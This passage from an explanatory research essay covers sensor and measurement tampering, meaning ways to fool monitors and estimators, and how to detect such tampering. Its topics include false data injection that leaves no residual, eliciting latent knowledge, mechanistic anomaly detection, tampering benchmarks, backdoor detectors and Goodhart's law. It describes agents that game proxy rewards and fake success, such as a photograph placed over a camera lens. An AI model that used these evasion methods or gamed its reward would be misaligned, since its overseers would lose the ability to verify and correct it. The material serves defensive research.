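To hide the leak from the dynamic monitor, the agent has to raise the sensor's float by another 1 cm relative to the water at every step. The reading then stays at 50, as it would for an untouched tank. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that static monitors cannot detect any attack that changes only the physical state. To evade a dynamic monitor, the attacker has to keep the readings consistent with the system's equations at every instant. One of their simulated attacks does this while stealing water from a reservoir.

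Pasqualetti and colleagues also consider *active* monitors, which inject signals that the attacker does not know about. Suppose the operator adds 5 cm of water to the tank without warning. The raised float still adds the same amount to the true level, so the reading rises by the expected 5 cm. They prove that in linear systems, injected signals never help against the worst possible attack. Injected signals do help against weaker attacks. A replay of old readings would not show the extra water, and a photograph of a box would not change when someone moved the real box.

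These results assume an attacker who knows the system's equations and its full state at all times. They show that a suitable false signal exists, but a robot arm may be unable to produce it.

### Errors that leave no residual

Many monitors check for disagreement among sensors. In an electricity grid, the control centre uses meter readings z to estimate the grid's state x, such as the voltage angles at its nodes. A common approximation is z = Hx + e, where the matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state and e is measurement error. The estimate x̂ is the state that best fits the readings. The *residual* z − Hx̂ is the part of the readings that x̂ does not explain, and an alarm sounds if it is too large.

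Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that some errors never change the residual, which is the difference between a reading and its estimated value. For example, if three equally accurate thermometers in one room all read 20 degrees, the best estimate is their average, 20. If an agent warms one thermometer by 3 degrees, the readings become 23, 20 and 20, the average rises to 21, and the residuals are 2, −1 and −1. If the agent warms all three by 3 degrees, the average rises to 23 and every residual stays zero.

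The general result takes one line. If the attacker adds errors of the form Hc, the best estimate moves by c, and the new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat x + c) = z - H\hat x.$$

The false readings pass the check whenever the original ones would have. Such errors are exactly those that a real change c in the state would have produced. For the three thermometers, H is a column of three ones, so the errors that don't affect the check are those that shift all three readings equally.

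An attacker may need to alter only a few sensors. In simulations of a grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that changing 10 meters was usually enough to give one state variable a chosen false value. But the attacker must know how the grid is configured and be able to change the right meters.

Errors that do leave a residual can still make the estimator reject the wrong sensor. If the agent warms two of the thermometers, the readings are 23, 23 and 20, the average is 22, and the residuals are 1, 1 and −2. The thermometer that the agent left alone now has the largest residual, so a rule that discards the reading with the largest residual would discard the only correct one and raise the estimate to 23. Power engineers had already noticed that bad readings could interact in this way and had developed methods to deal with them. According to Liu and colleagues, all those methods still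 relied on the size of the residual to detect bad readings.

### How many corrupted sensors can an estimator correct?

When the three thermometers read 23, 20 and 20, an estimator can do better than average them. If it knows that the agent can corrupt at most one, it can infer that the temperature is 20, because 23 would mean that two were wrong. With only two thermometers, reading 23 and 20, either could be the corrupted one. In general, if q out of 2q sensors are corrupted and agree with one another, the estimator can't tell which half is corrupted. Correcting for q corrupted sensors of the same quantity therefore takes at least 2q + 1 sensors.

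Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, prove a general version for linear systems without noise. An estimator can correct any q corrupted sensors if and only if every pair of different starting states would produce different readings, at some point, on more than 2q sensors. The number it can correct is therefore always less than half the total. Chong, Wakaiki and Hespanha, in *Observability of linear systems under adversarial attacks*, reach the same limit for systems that change continuously. They had expected that one more sensor than the attacker could corrupt might be enough, and found it "somewhat unexpected" that the total had to be more than double the number the attacker could corrupt.

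Detecting corruption takes fewer sensors than correcting it. If the agent tampers with the three thermometers, their readings will differ unless it shifts all three equally. An estimator can therefore detect that something is wrong when two are corrupted, but it cannot identify which two.

The number of corrupted sensors an estimator can correct depends on how many sensors show the difference that matters, which may be far fewer than the total. Suppose a cart moves at a constant speed and has three position sensors and three speed sensors. Two carts that start in different places at the same speed give different readings only on the position sensors. To correct q corrupted sensors, the estimator needs more than 2q sensors that show the difference. Here it has three, so it can correct only one corrupted sensor out of six. If an agent shifts the readings of two position sensors by 10 metres,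 most of the position readings are wrong, and the estimator cannot detect this from the speed readings.

*Secure State Estimation* (2015) connects this to error-correcting codes, which recover a message after some of its symbols have changed. If any θ of the p sensors are enough to work out the state, an estimator can correct for corrupted sensors as long as there are fewer than (p − θ + 1)/2 of them. With five sensors, it can correct for two if any single sensor is enough to determine the state, but only one if three are needed.

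The rule also assumes a limit on how many sensors the agent corrupts, but one action can corrupt several at once. One large photograph can cover two lenses that sit side by side, and one heater can warm every thermometer on a wall. Five cameras mounted together may give little more protection than one. A decoy, such as foil in the box, avoids the rule because it corrupts no sensor, so the cameras' readings stay consistent.

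### Learned detectors and physically consistent readings

*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) extends the limit on residuals to learned detectors and to more realistic models of the grid, which replace the linear approximation with the nonlinear equations that govern alternating current. Without noise, the readings that these equations allow form a surface in the space of all conceivable readings. Xiao and Weng call this surface the measurement manifold. For the three thermometers, it is the line on which all three readings are equal. A residual test measures how far the readings are from this surface, so it does not reject false readings that lie on it. The limit follows from the surface itself and does not depend on what the attacker knows about the grid.

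Xiao and Weng compared the standard residual test with a neural network detector on simulated grids with 14 to 200 nodes. The network was trained to compress and reconstruct normal readings, and it raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. When set to accept 95% of normal readings, both detectors accepted more than 95% of the physically consistent false ones. The network missed more of them than the residual test did. Xiao and Weng explain that the network checks consistency from data alone, without explicitly using the physical equations.

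Training a network on normal readings does not by itself solve the problem, because the network learns which readings go together, and those in a consistent fake do. But a fake that passes a residual test may still be distinguishable from real readings. Its readings can be physically possible but very unlikely, such as a city using as much power at four in the morning as at noon. The grid may also be unable to move from one consistent state to another in the time available. These tests looked at readings from one moment at a time, so a detector that used the history might catch some of the fakes they missed.

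### Why did the estimator miss the fake?

An estimator can mistake fake success for real success because the two produce identical readings in principle, because the readings differ too little to distinguish with the available data, or because the estimator never learned to use a clear difference between them. These cases need largely different remedies, even though the outcome looks the same.

A photograph that matches the camera's normal error rate can, in principle, produce the same readings as real success. More reports, a larger network or thousands of labelled examples of the fake would not lower the best possible error rate for telling the two apart. The designers need something besides these readings, such as another kind of sensor or a better-founded prior. If a model predicted the result of its action when choosing it, its internal state might also contain evidence that the sensors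 lack.

An estimator needs enough data to tell the photograph that reads positive 96% of the time from a full box. It can hardly do so with 100 reports, but can do so reliably with 10,000. These figures assume that the reports are independent. A hundred video frames taken within a second share the same light, angle and shadows, and may provide little more information than one frame. The agent can also affect how much data the estimator receives, for example by ending the task early.

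In the drawer experiments of Luo and colleagues, the images showed which drawer was open, but Robometer did not use this difference and scored wrong-drawer failures almost as high as successes. Training on examples of the right and wrong drawers could in principle fix this, but more images of the same kind would not. Extra readings can even make such an error worse, as the second false report did for the estimator that had never encountered a photograph.

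Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that a test can also fail in this way when its assumptions are only slightly wrong. They study tests designed to tolerate corruption up to a certain level. For some pairs of hypotheses, if the true level is even slightly higher, the sum of the test's two error probabilities approaches 1 as the number of readings grows without limit, which is the same sum as deciding by coin flip.

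Engineers can sometimes find out which problem they have by training a separate classifier on readings from successes that people have labelled as real or fake. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time on a new set of examples that is half real and half fake, the total variation distance is at least about 0.8 by the testing bound. The readings therefore contain the difference, and the original estimator failed to use it.

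If the classifier does no better than chance, the engineers can't tell whether real and fake success produce identical readings, or whether the classifier had too few examples or was too simple to find the difference. If it does well, that shows only that it can detect the fakes in the test. A classifier that recognises photographs by their white borders would pass, but it would miss a photograph whose border the robot had trimmed off.

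## Could the model know the difference even when the sensors do not?

A real part in the box and a good photograph of one can produce the same camera images, but the robot has to move its arm differently in each case. A model that predicts the images from the robot's planned movements may therefore have to compute which case will occur, even though its predicted images are the same in both. If engineers could read this intermediate result, they could reject the photograph without better sensors.

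Christiano and colleagues call this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. Suppose one sequence of actions in their diamond vault lets a thief take the diamond and leave a fake in its place. The *predictor*, the model that predicts the camera's images, still predicts a diamond on camera after the theft. They argue that its internal computation must therefore reflect the fake somehow, because otherwise it would have no basis for that prediction. Saying that the model "knows" about the fake means little more than this, plus the hope that another program could tell from the computation whether the diamond is real.

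ELK applies when the robot's recorded movements distinguish the real part from the photograph, but people and the estimator can't interpret those movements. It can't help when the two are indistinguishable even with the movements included. It also needs a model that predicts the images. Robometer only receives images, so if a photograph looks exactly like a full box, nothing in its input would lead it to represent the two differently. A robot that found the trick by trial and error may never have predicted the images.

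### Two reporters that fit the same data

To read the predictor's internal state, Christiano and colleagues add a second output, called a *reporter*. It shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People supply the answers for training, so the training set can contain only situations that people understand. For example, it could include a vault operated by a weak AI, which might sometimes try to tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone would notice.

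Training could produce a *direct translator*, which finds the answer in the predictor's internal state and puts it in human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every position, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. Training could also produce a *human simulator*, which takes only the actions and the images and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

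For the packing robot, the two would answer the question "Is the part in the box?" as follows.

| Run | Truth | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full box in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty box in plain view | No | No | No | No |
| Photograph hanging crookedly | No | No | No | No |
| Photograph placed perfectly | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Training compares the reporter's answers with the person's. On the first three kinds of run, both reporters match the person every time, so they have the same error and training favours neither. Adding perfectly placed photographs to the training set would make things worse, because the person would wrongly label them "yes".

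Ordinary labelling mistakes also favour the simulator. Suppose people mislabel 5 of 1,000 runs because a shadow falls across the box. The translator disagrees with those 5 labels, while a perfect simulator reproduces all 1,000. A robot scored by the simulator's answers has the same reason as before to put up the photograph.

When there are no such mistakes, the outcome may depend on which reporter is easier to learn. If the predictor already has a variable for whether the part is in the box, translating that variable takes one step, far fewer than simulating a person's judgement. If the predictor tracks something more like individual atoms, picking out "the part" could be harder than imitating the person. Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work on ELK, describes the core difficulty as learning a mapping between an AI's model of the world and a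 human's.

Researchers have looked for training rules that would favour the translator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for instance by being harder to predict or more sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. But a reporter can satisfy such a rule by answering at random. Suppose a person who saw the video would give the part an 82% chance of being in the box. The reporter can use an irrelevant detail of the predictor's state as a source of randomness, answering "yes" 82% of the time and "no" otherwise. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state but give no information about the box beyond what the person already believed.

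*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model to respond under oversight that ranges from poor to good, then having it respond in use as if to an ideal evaluator. The paper cites evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find truth-related information in a model's internal state without labelled examples. The method still depends on how the model generalises, because the training includes no ideal evaluator. The model might generalise by imitating a more careful person, who would also be fooled by a perfect photograph.

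### Looking for an unusual reason

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022) proposes another approach, which doesn't need a reporter. Engineers would start with runs in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there, and look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, of why it predicts a diamond on those runs. When it predicts a diamond on a new run, they would check whether the same explanation applies. If it didn't, they would flag the run, even if they couldn't say what had happened.

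In the essay's example, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. Normally the image stays the same because the camera receives light from a stable arrangement of atoms. That explanation fails for the swap. The arrangement was not stable, and the image stayed the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The essay argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would not count as normal. Atoms usually stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them, whereas in this case a large disturbance would happen to restore the same arrangement.

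*Mechanistic* anomaly detection differs from ordinary anomaly detection in looking for unusual processing rather than unusual inputs. A box under blue light is an unusual input, but the predictor may process it in the normal way.

The essay states the problem for a function f, which combines the model with some property of its output. A new input x\* gives a value that differs from the average on the trusted runs by f(x\*) − E[f], and the task is to find how much of this difference the normal causes explain. For the packing robot, let f be the predicted probability that the camera reports a full box. Suppose the predictor contains a variable P, which is 1 if the part is in the box, and a variable Q, which is 1 if a photograph covers the lens, and that

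$$f = 0.05 + 0.90\,\max(P, Q).$$

In the trusted runs Q is always 0 and half the boxes are full, so f averages 0.5. A new run gives 0.95, which is 0.45 above the average. Setting Q to its usual value of 0 shows how much of this difference P explains. If the part is in the box, f stays at 0.95 and P explains all of it. If there is only a photograph, f drops to 0.05. P alone would have made the prediction 0.45 below the average, so something else must account for the high value.

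A real network has no variables labelled P and Q, so most of the work is finding something that plays their role. When the essay appeared, the Alignment Research Center had no adequate definition of an explanation, and it thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for the relevant behaviour would be impossible.

One of the small test problems the essay suggests uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A *glider* is a small pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. With one sensor at position (25, 25) and another at (75, 75), a glider that sets off the first will set off the second 200 steps later. Two separate gliders with the right timing would produce the same readings. A model trained to predict the sensors from the starting grid would have to keep track of the gliders. The challenge is to tell from the model's internal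 computation whether one glider or two set off the sensors.

### A test that cannot tell 561 from a prime

The plan assumes that different reasons for a good reading leave different traces in the predictor, and that a reasonably fast program can find the difference. Paul Christiano's follow-up essay for the Alignment Research Center, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, questions this with an example from number theory.

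The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random whole number a smaller than n, divides aⁿ by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail within a few tries. For example, 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 is not prime. But 561 passes for every a, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17.

The reason is a fact about primes known as Fermat's little theorem: if p is prime and does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For the factors 3, 11 and 17, the exponents p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, and all of them divide 560:

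$$560 = 2 \times 280 = 10 \times 56 = 16 \times 35$$

So a⁵⁶⁰ = (a²)²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and the same argument works for 11 and 17. Multiplying by a shows that a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder when divided by each of these primes. If one of the primes divides a, both remainders are 0. The difference a⁵⁶¹ − a is therefore divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and hence by 561.

These numbers are called Carmichael numbers. A Carmichael number n has at least two prime factors, none repeated, and p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime factor p. A prime n meets this divisibility condition trivially, because its only prime factor is n itself. Primes and Carmichael numbers pass the test for different reasons, and the result does not show which reason applied.

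This becomes a problem when someone searches for numbers that pass. Suppose people could recognise primes only by this test, and asked a computer for a prime above 3 whose digits add up to 12. No such prime exists, because every number with that digit sum is divisible by 3. The computer would return 561, which passes the test but isn't prime. Similarly, a search for actions that lead to good camera images could return a fake if real success is rare or difficult, and the predictor might contain no information that distinguishes the fake from real success, just as the Fermat test has none that distinguishes 561 from a prime.

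In that case, changing how engineers train a reporter would not help, because no reward can produce honest answers that no efficient program can compute. Studying the network's internals would face the same problem.

Primes are not a true counterexample, because better tests exist. The Rabin–Miller test also looks at what happens on the way to a⁵⁶⁰. For a = 2 and n = 561, repeated squaring gives these remainders:

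$$2^{35} \to 263,\quad 2^{70} \to 166,\quad 2^{140} \to 67,\quad 2^{280} \to 1$$

If n is prime, a number whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n must itself leave a remainder of 1 or n − 1. But 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, and 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 cannot be prime. Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient method can tell them apart. He worried, though, that the Fermat test gives no obvious recipe for finding the better test. Mathematicians had no fast, robust test until the 1970s. Training might likewise find a good predictor with no way to find the program that would detect the fakes.

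Christiano estimated a roughly 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He made this estimate around the end of 2022, before the experiments described below. It concerns a guarantee that covers every possible predictor. Even without such a guarantee, a detector could catch every fake that a particular robot can produce. His essay also considers other solutions, such as hardening the sensors.

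### Four datasets of written tampering

The founding experiments came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets in which each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. A language model first learns to predict the measurements from the text, and the task is then to turn that model into a detector of the true outcome.

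| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A Python list still contains a Diamond object | Shine, hardness and printed contents | Code removes the diamond, leaves a hard rock and overrides the other two checks |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | Bank website, call to the bank, transaction records | The AI plans a fake bank website and forged records |
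| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | Three features that editing would add if it did | Edits made for other reasons add similar features |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | Test cases | A function meant to add two numbers doubles the first, and every test adds equal numbers |

In the *trusted* examples, the measurements always agree with the truth. The *untrusted* examples are harder and more varied, and the detector's training data omit their true outcomes. In some untrusted examples, every measurement is positive. These are real positives if the outcome occurred and fake positives if it did not. Each version of the diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 40% are real positives and 10% are fake.

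Roger and colleagues score a detector by its *real-versus-fake AUROC*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen real positive a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Simply training on the trusted examples runs into the problem of the two reporters, because the measurements and the truth always agree in those examples. Several techniques try to avoid this problem by using *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal state.

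*Probing for evidence of tampering* uses failed tampering attempts, in which the measurements disagree. For example, a robber's code might leave a hard rock in the vault but not alter the printed contents. The probe learns to distinguish such cases from trusted examples, in the hope that successful tampering looks similar inside the model. *Dirtiness probing* learns to distinguish trusted positives from all untrusted positives, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones.

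*Probing after concept erasure* removes from the internal state the direction that separates positive from negative measurements, then trains a probe on the trusted examples. To see why this could work, suppose the internal state has two coordinates, x for "all measurements are positive" and y for "the diamond is there". Real positives are at (1, 1), fake positives at (1, 0) and negatives at (0, 0). With four real positives for every fake one, the average positive is at (1, 0.8). Erasing the direction that runs from the negatives to this average leaves only y − 0.8x, up to scale, which is 0.2 for real positives, 0 for negatives and −0.8 for fakes. A probe that learns from trusted examples to rank positives above negatives will therefore rank the fakes lowest.

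If only one positive in a hundred is fake, the 0.2 falls to 0.01, and the probe has almost nothing to learn from. This is consistent with a result on the diamond dataset, where concept erasure outperformed the other probes only when fakes were common relative to real positives.

*Exclusion fine-tuning* adjusts the whole model. It still trains the model to predict each measurement separately, but leaves out untrusted positives when training it to predict whether all the measurements will be positive. The aim is to tie that overall prediction to the diamond and not to signs of tampering.

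On the diamond dataset, all four techniques beat the simple baselines. With a code model of 350 million parameters, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues also tried setting a cut-off without true labels by treating the scores as a mixture of two bell curves. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, and the two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. The paper describes the techniques' performance as close to that of a probe trained on the true labels in one place, but as not close in another.

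On the generated stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best, but it did far worse than a probe trained on true labels, which was nearly perfect. Probes trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fakes above real successes. On text properties, probing for evidence of tampering clearly beat the simple baselines but again did worse than the probe trained on true labels. On function correctness, no technique beat the baselines. The model also predicted the measurements less accurately on these last two datasets, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.84, than on the first two, where they were above 0.9.

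Another likely reason for the difference is that measurements of a diamond usually disagree because someone has interfered, whereas a program that passes three tests and fails two may just have a bug. Disagreement between tests is therefore poor evidence of tampering.

The evidence probe, the most successful technique, stopped working on a variant of the stories in which Roger and colleagues added a passage stating whether the auditor's checks would disagree and whether evidence of tampering would turn up. The probe had apparently learned to predict whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering rather than whether tampering had occurred, which made it a kind of human simulator. Some versions trained from scratch, without first learning to predict measurements, reached 0.90 to 0.95 on this variant.

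No agent learned to tamper in any of these experiments. The researchers wrote the code templates for the diamond dataset by hand and instructed GPT-4 to write stories about tampering. The detectors did about as well on kinds of action left out of their training, which is encouraging, but none of the tampering in the data had been adapted to evade them. An agent trained against a detector would tend to keep using whichever fakes the detector missed.

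The datasets also do not involve knowledge that humans could not obtain. GPT-4 produced the labels for both what the auditor in a story would find and whether the AI really made the money, so asking a capable model would solve at least that dataset. Roger and colleagues avoided this approach because they expected it to fail in harder cases, where a model's answer might reflect what people would think.

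### Models with two ways of answering

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether detectors can identify a change in how a model works. In this study from the research group EleutherAI, they trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a question included a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it included a name like Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, judging the sentiment of a text and comparing city populations.

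The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four Alice-like names. Johnston and colleagues then tested them on hard questions with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. A detector therefore had to accept unfamiliar questions and names while flagging the faulty rule.

Many of the detectors measured how far the model's internal state was from its average on the trusted examples. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, scales each shift by how much the trusted examples vary in that direction. A shift of 2 units is four standard deviations in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.5, but only half of one where it is 4. Other detectors used estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer.

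The table gives the AUROC for telling Bob-like from Alice-like examples, averaged over detectors and for the best one.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

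No detector worked across all models and tasks. Some scores were low because Llama never really learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name on a few tasks, which left little to detect. That does not explain the results on the population and sentiment tasks, where Llama did learn to. The population task was also complicated by a sharp shift in the right answers, from mostly "true" on easy questions to "false" on hard ones, but Mistral's detectors still worked there.

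A detector can also score well for the wrong reason. In an earlier version of the task, every normal example contained the name Alice and every faulty one the name Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing the name. When Johnston and colleagues used more names, a standard detector on Mistral did no better on any task except modular addition, and often did much worse. On modular addition, the best detector scored 0.999 even though Mistral had barely learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name. That detector may have been picking up the names rather than a difference in how the model worked out its answers.

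Running several detectors may add less protection than it seems to. The scores of two detectors that read the network's internal state had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. Detectors based on the effects of parts of the network were less correlated with the first kind, at 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

### Comparing examples by changing the weights

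A detector that reads internal states has another weakness, which is that training can make normal and abnormal states look alike. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid reading them. They make many slightly altered copies of a network and record how the changes affect its loss, a measure of error, on each example. If two examples rely on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should raise the loss on both. The detector's score for a new example x is its average correlation with the trusted examples z:

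$$\text{score}(x) = \operatorname*{mean}_{z \,\in\, \text{trusted}} \operatorname{Corr}_w\big[\ell(z; w),\; \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big]$$

Here w stands for the altered weights, ℓ is the loss and ŷ is the network's own original answer to x, so the detector does not need the correct answer. A low score means the trusted examples do not account for the network's behaviour on x.

Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on *backdoors*, hidden rules that make a network misbehave when its input contains a trigger. In one test, a language model answered normally unless a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The new detector scored an AUROC of 0.982, while four detectors that read internal states scored between 0.454 and 0.761. In another test, the researchers trained the model to make its internal states look normal when the trigger was present. The new detector scored 1.000,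 and the best of the others scored 0.910.

They also tried the quirky addition task and separated Alice from Bob perfectly. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, the names were always Alice and Bob, and Johnston and colleagues had already found detectors that scored 1.000 on a harder version of addition. The city population and sentiment tasks would have been more demanding.

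The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per example for a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that read internal states. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm cases that a faster detector has flagged. The method also needs trusted examples in which the network worked normally, and a correct output alone does not show that it did. In an image model, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted examples secretly contained the same trigger.

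It is uncertain how far these results apply to cameras and photographs. Keenan and colleagues' theory of why the method works assumes that a hidden mechanism uses parts of the network that barely affect normal behaviour. This fits backdoors well, because an attacker wants ordinary performance to stay intact. But a model that predicts a photograph over the lens may handle colour, shape and position with much of the same machinery it uses for a real part. Damaging that machinery would raise the loss on both, so the photograph could look normal.

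## When does raising a proxy fail to raise the target?

A photograph over the lens raises the estimator's belief without filling the box. Exam grades, credit scores and sales figures have the same weakness, and economists studied it long before anyone trained an estimator to score a robot. All of these are *proxies*, measured quantities that stand in for a target. A proxy depends on the target, but also on other things that an agent can change:

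$$P = f(T, M)$$

P is the proxy, T is the target, and M is everything else the agent can influence that affects P. Raising P by raising T is *improvement*. Raising P through M, while T stays the same or falls, is *gaming*. In a causal influence diagram, these are separate paths from the agent's action to its score.

A strong correlation between P and T in past data does not show which of the two will happen. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the example of a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Skilled programmers may contribute more, or contributing may make people more skilled. Suppose the company measures both quantities in standard deviations from the average and finds a correlation of 0.6. Two models fit:

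$$\text{skill} = 0.6 \times \text{contributions} + \text{chance} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{contributions} = 0.6 \times \text{skill} + \text{chance}$$

If every variable follows a bell curve, the two models predict exactly the same data, so they can't be distinguished using data on past applicants, however many there are. If the company then announces that it rewards contributions, and every applicant makes one standard deviation more of them, average skill rises by 0.6 under the first model but doesn't change under the second.

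### Dividing effort between work and appearance

Suppose an agent has one unit of effort to divide between real work t and appearance m. The target is t, and the proxy is t + 2m. If the agent spends all its effort, m = 1 − t, and so

$$P = t + 2(1 - t) = 2 - t.$$

Any effort the agent moves from appearance to real work lowers the proxy. The agent therefore maximizes the proxy by spending all its effort on appearance, which gives a proxy of 2 and a target of 0. An agent that did only real work would get 1 on both, so anyone who compared the two agents by the proxy would prefer the one with a target of 0.

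The result is this extreme because each unit of effort adds the same amount. If returns diminish, so that the target is √t and the proxy is √t + 2√m, the agent puts 0.2 of its effort into real work (t) and 0.8 into appearance (m). The target is then about 0.45, compared with 1 for an agent that does only real work.

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. A bonus for the well-measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. They concluded that an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, provided the worker would do some of every task anyway, as a teacher would still teach without a bonus for test results. That remedy doesn't carry over easily to an agent that has learned only from its score, because without the score it has no reason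 to do any of the tasks.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) traces the idea through several fields. Steven Kerr described organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another, such as universities that reward grades and hope for knowledge. Goodhart and Donald Campbell noticed people gaming the measures that governments use to set policy. Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British university teaching, gave the best-known wording: "once a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

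In the effort example, the loss is at most one unit of the target, but losses can be much larger. Hadfield-Menell gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete description of what a person wants makes that person arbitrarily worse off. This happens because everything the person cares about draws on shared resources, so an agent can keep taking from whatever the description leaves out to increase what it includes.

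David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four kinds of failure in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). To illustrate them, suppose engineers use a box's weight as a proxy for the number of undamaged parts in it.

| Kind | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High values of the proxy are partly luck | The scale errs at random, and the heaviest reading is probably one that erred upwards |
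| Extremal | The usual relation breaks down at unusual values | In overfilled boxes, the parts crush each other |
| Causal | An action changes the proxy without going through the target | A brick adds weight but no parts |
| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends | A robot that earns rewards for weight learns what the scale will accept and chooses its bricks to match |

The regressional kind is the mildest. If the true weights and the scale's errors vary equally, a box that reads 4 kg above average is about 2 kg above average. Choosing the box with the highest reading still gets a heavier box, though it weighs less than its reading. With the other kinds, the target can stay the same or fall as the proxy rises.

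Steering the estimator is by definition a causal failure, because the agent raises the score in a way that does not achieve the target. It can also be an extremal, regressional or adversarial failure. Placing a photograph over the lens is also extremal if the estimator learned only from uncovered lenses. A robot that searches a thousand manoeuvres for the highest predicted success will tend to pick one that the estimator overrates, which is a regressional failure. The failure is best described as adversarial when the agent has a model of the estimator and picks actions for their effect on it. A robot that stumbles on a trick in training has no such model, although the training process favours the same actions.

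*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a typical progression that is mostly extremal. Early in training, a high proxy score accompanies real quality. Stronger optimisation then pushes the agent towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the proxy stops tracking quality. Gaming can also happen without this shift. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, the robot only repeated a familiar mistake more often.

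### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Research on *strategic classification* deals with scoring rules for people who change their behaviour in order to score well. Early work mostly treated every such change as gaming and looked for rules that resist it. Miller and colleagues separate gaming from improvement by the effect on the target. Let Y be the target before people respond to a scoring rule f, and Y_f the target afterwards. The improvement is

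$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y_f] - \mathbb{E}[Y].$$

If this is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming.

They then prove that anyone who can reliably design rules of the first kind can also work out what causes what. Suppose a method takes past data and how hard each feature is to change, and either returns a rule that brings improvement or reports that none exists. Suppose also that it is applied to the data on contributions and skill, with people able to change their contributions freely but nothing else. The method must return a rule if contributions cause skill, and must report that none exists if skill causes contributions, because changing contributions then can't improve skill. Its output therefore shows which one causes the other, which generally can't be determined from past data alone. Repeating this for each link gives the direction of every arrow in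 a causal diagram whose links are already known.

The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the cause raises the effect on average. This holds in a broad class of models where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. The assumption fails if the effect is the cause multiplied by a random number that averages zero, because the two are related but no change to the cause shifts the average effect. Miller and colleagues stress that they have not shown good incentives to be impossible, since people can learn causes by experiment, but they doubt that anyone will design such incentives without some causal reasoning.

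It would be convenient if designers could simply leave out features that don't cause the target. Another example from the same paper shows that this rule of thumb is unreliable. Adapted to the hiring case, study x raises skill, and skill raises contributions z. The company rewards only contributions, which have no effect on skill. Suppose that changing the two costs an applicant

$$\tfrac12\,(1.25\,x^2 - xz + z^2).$$

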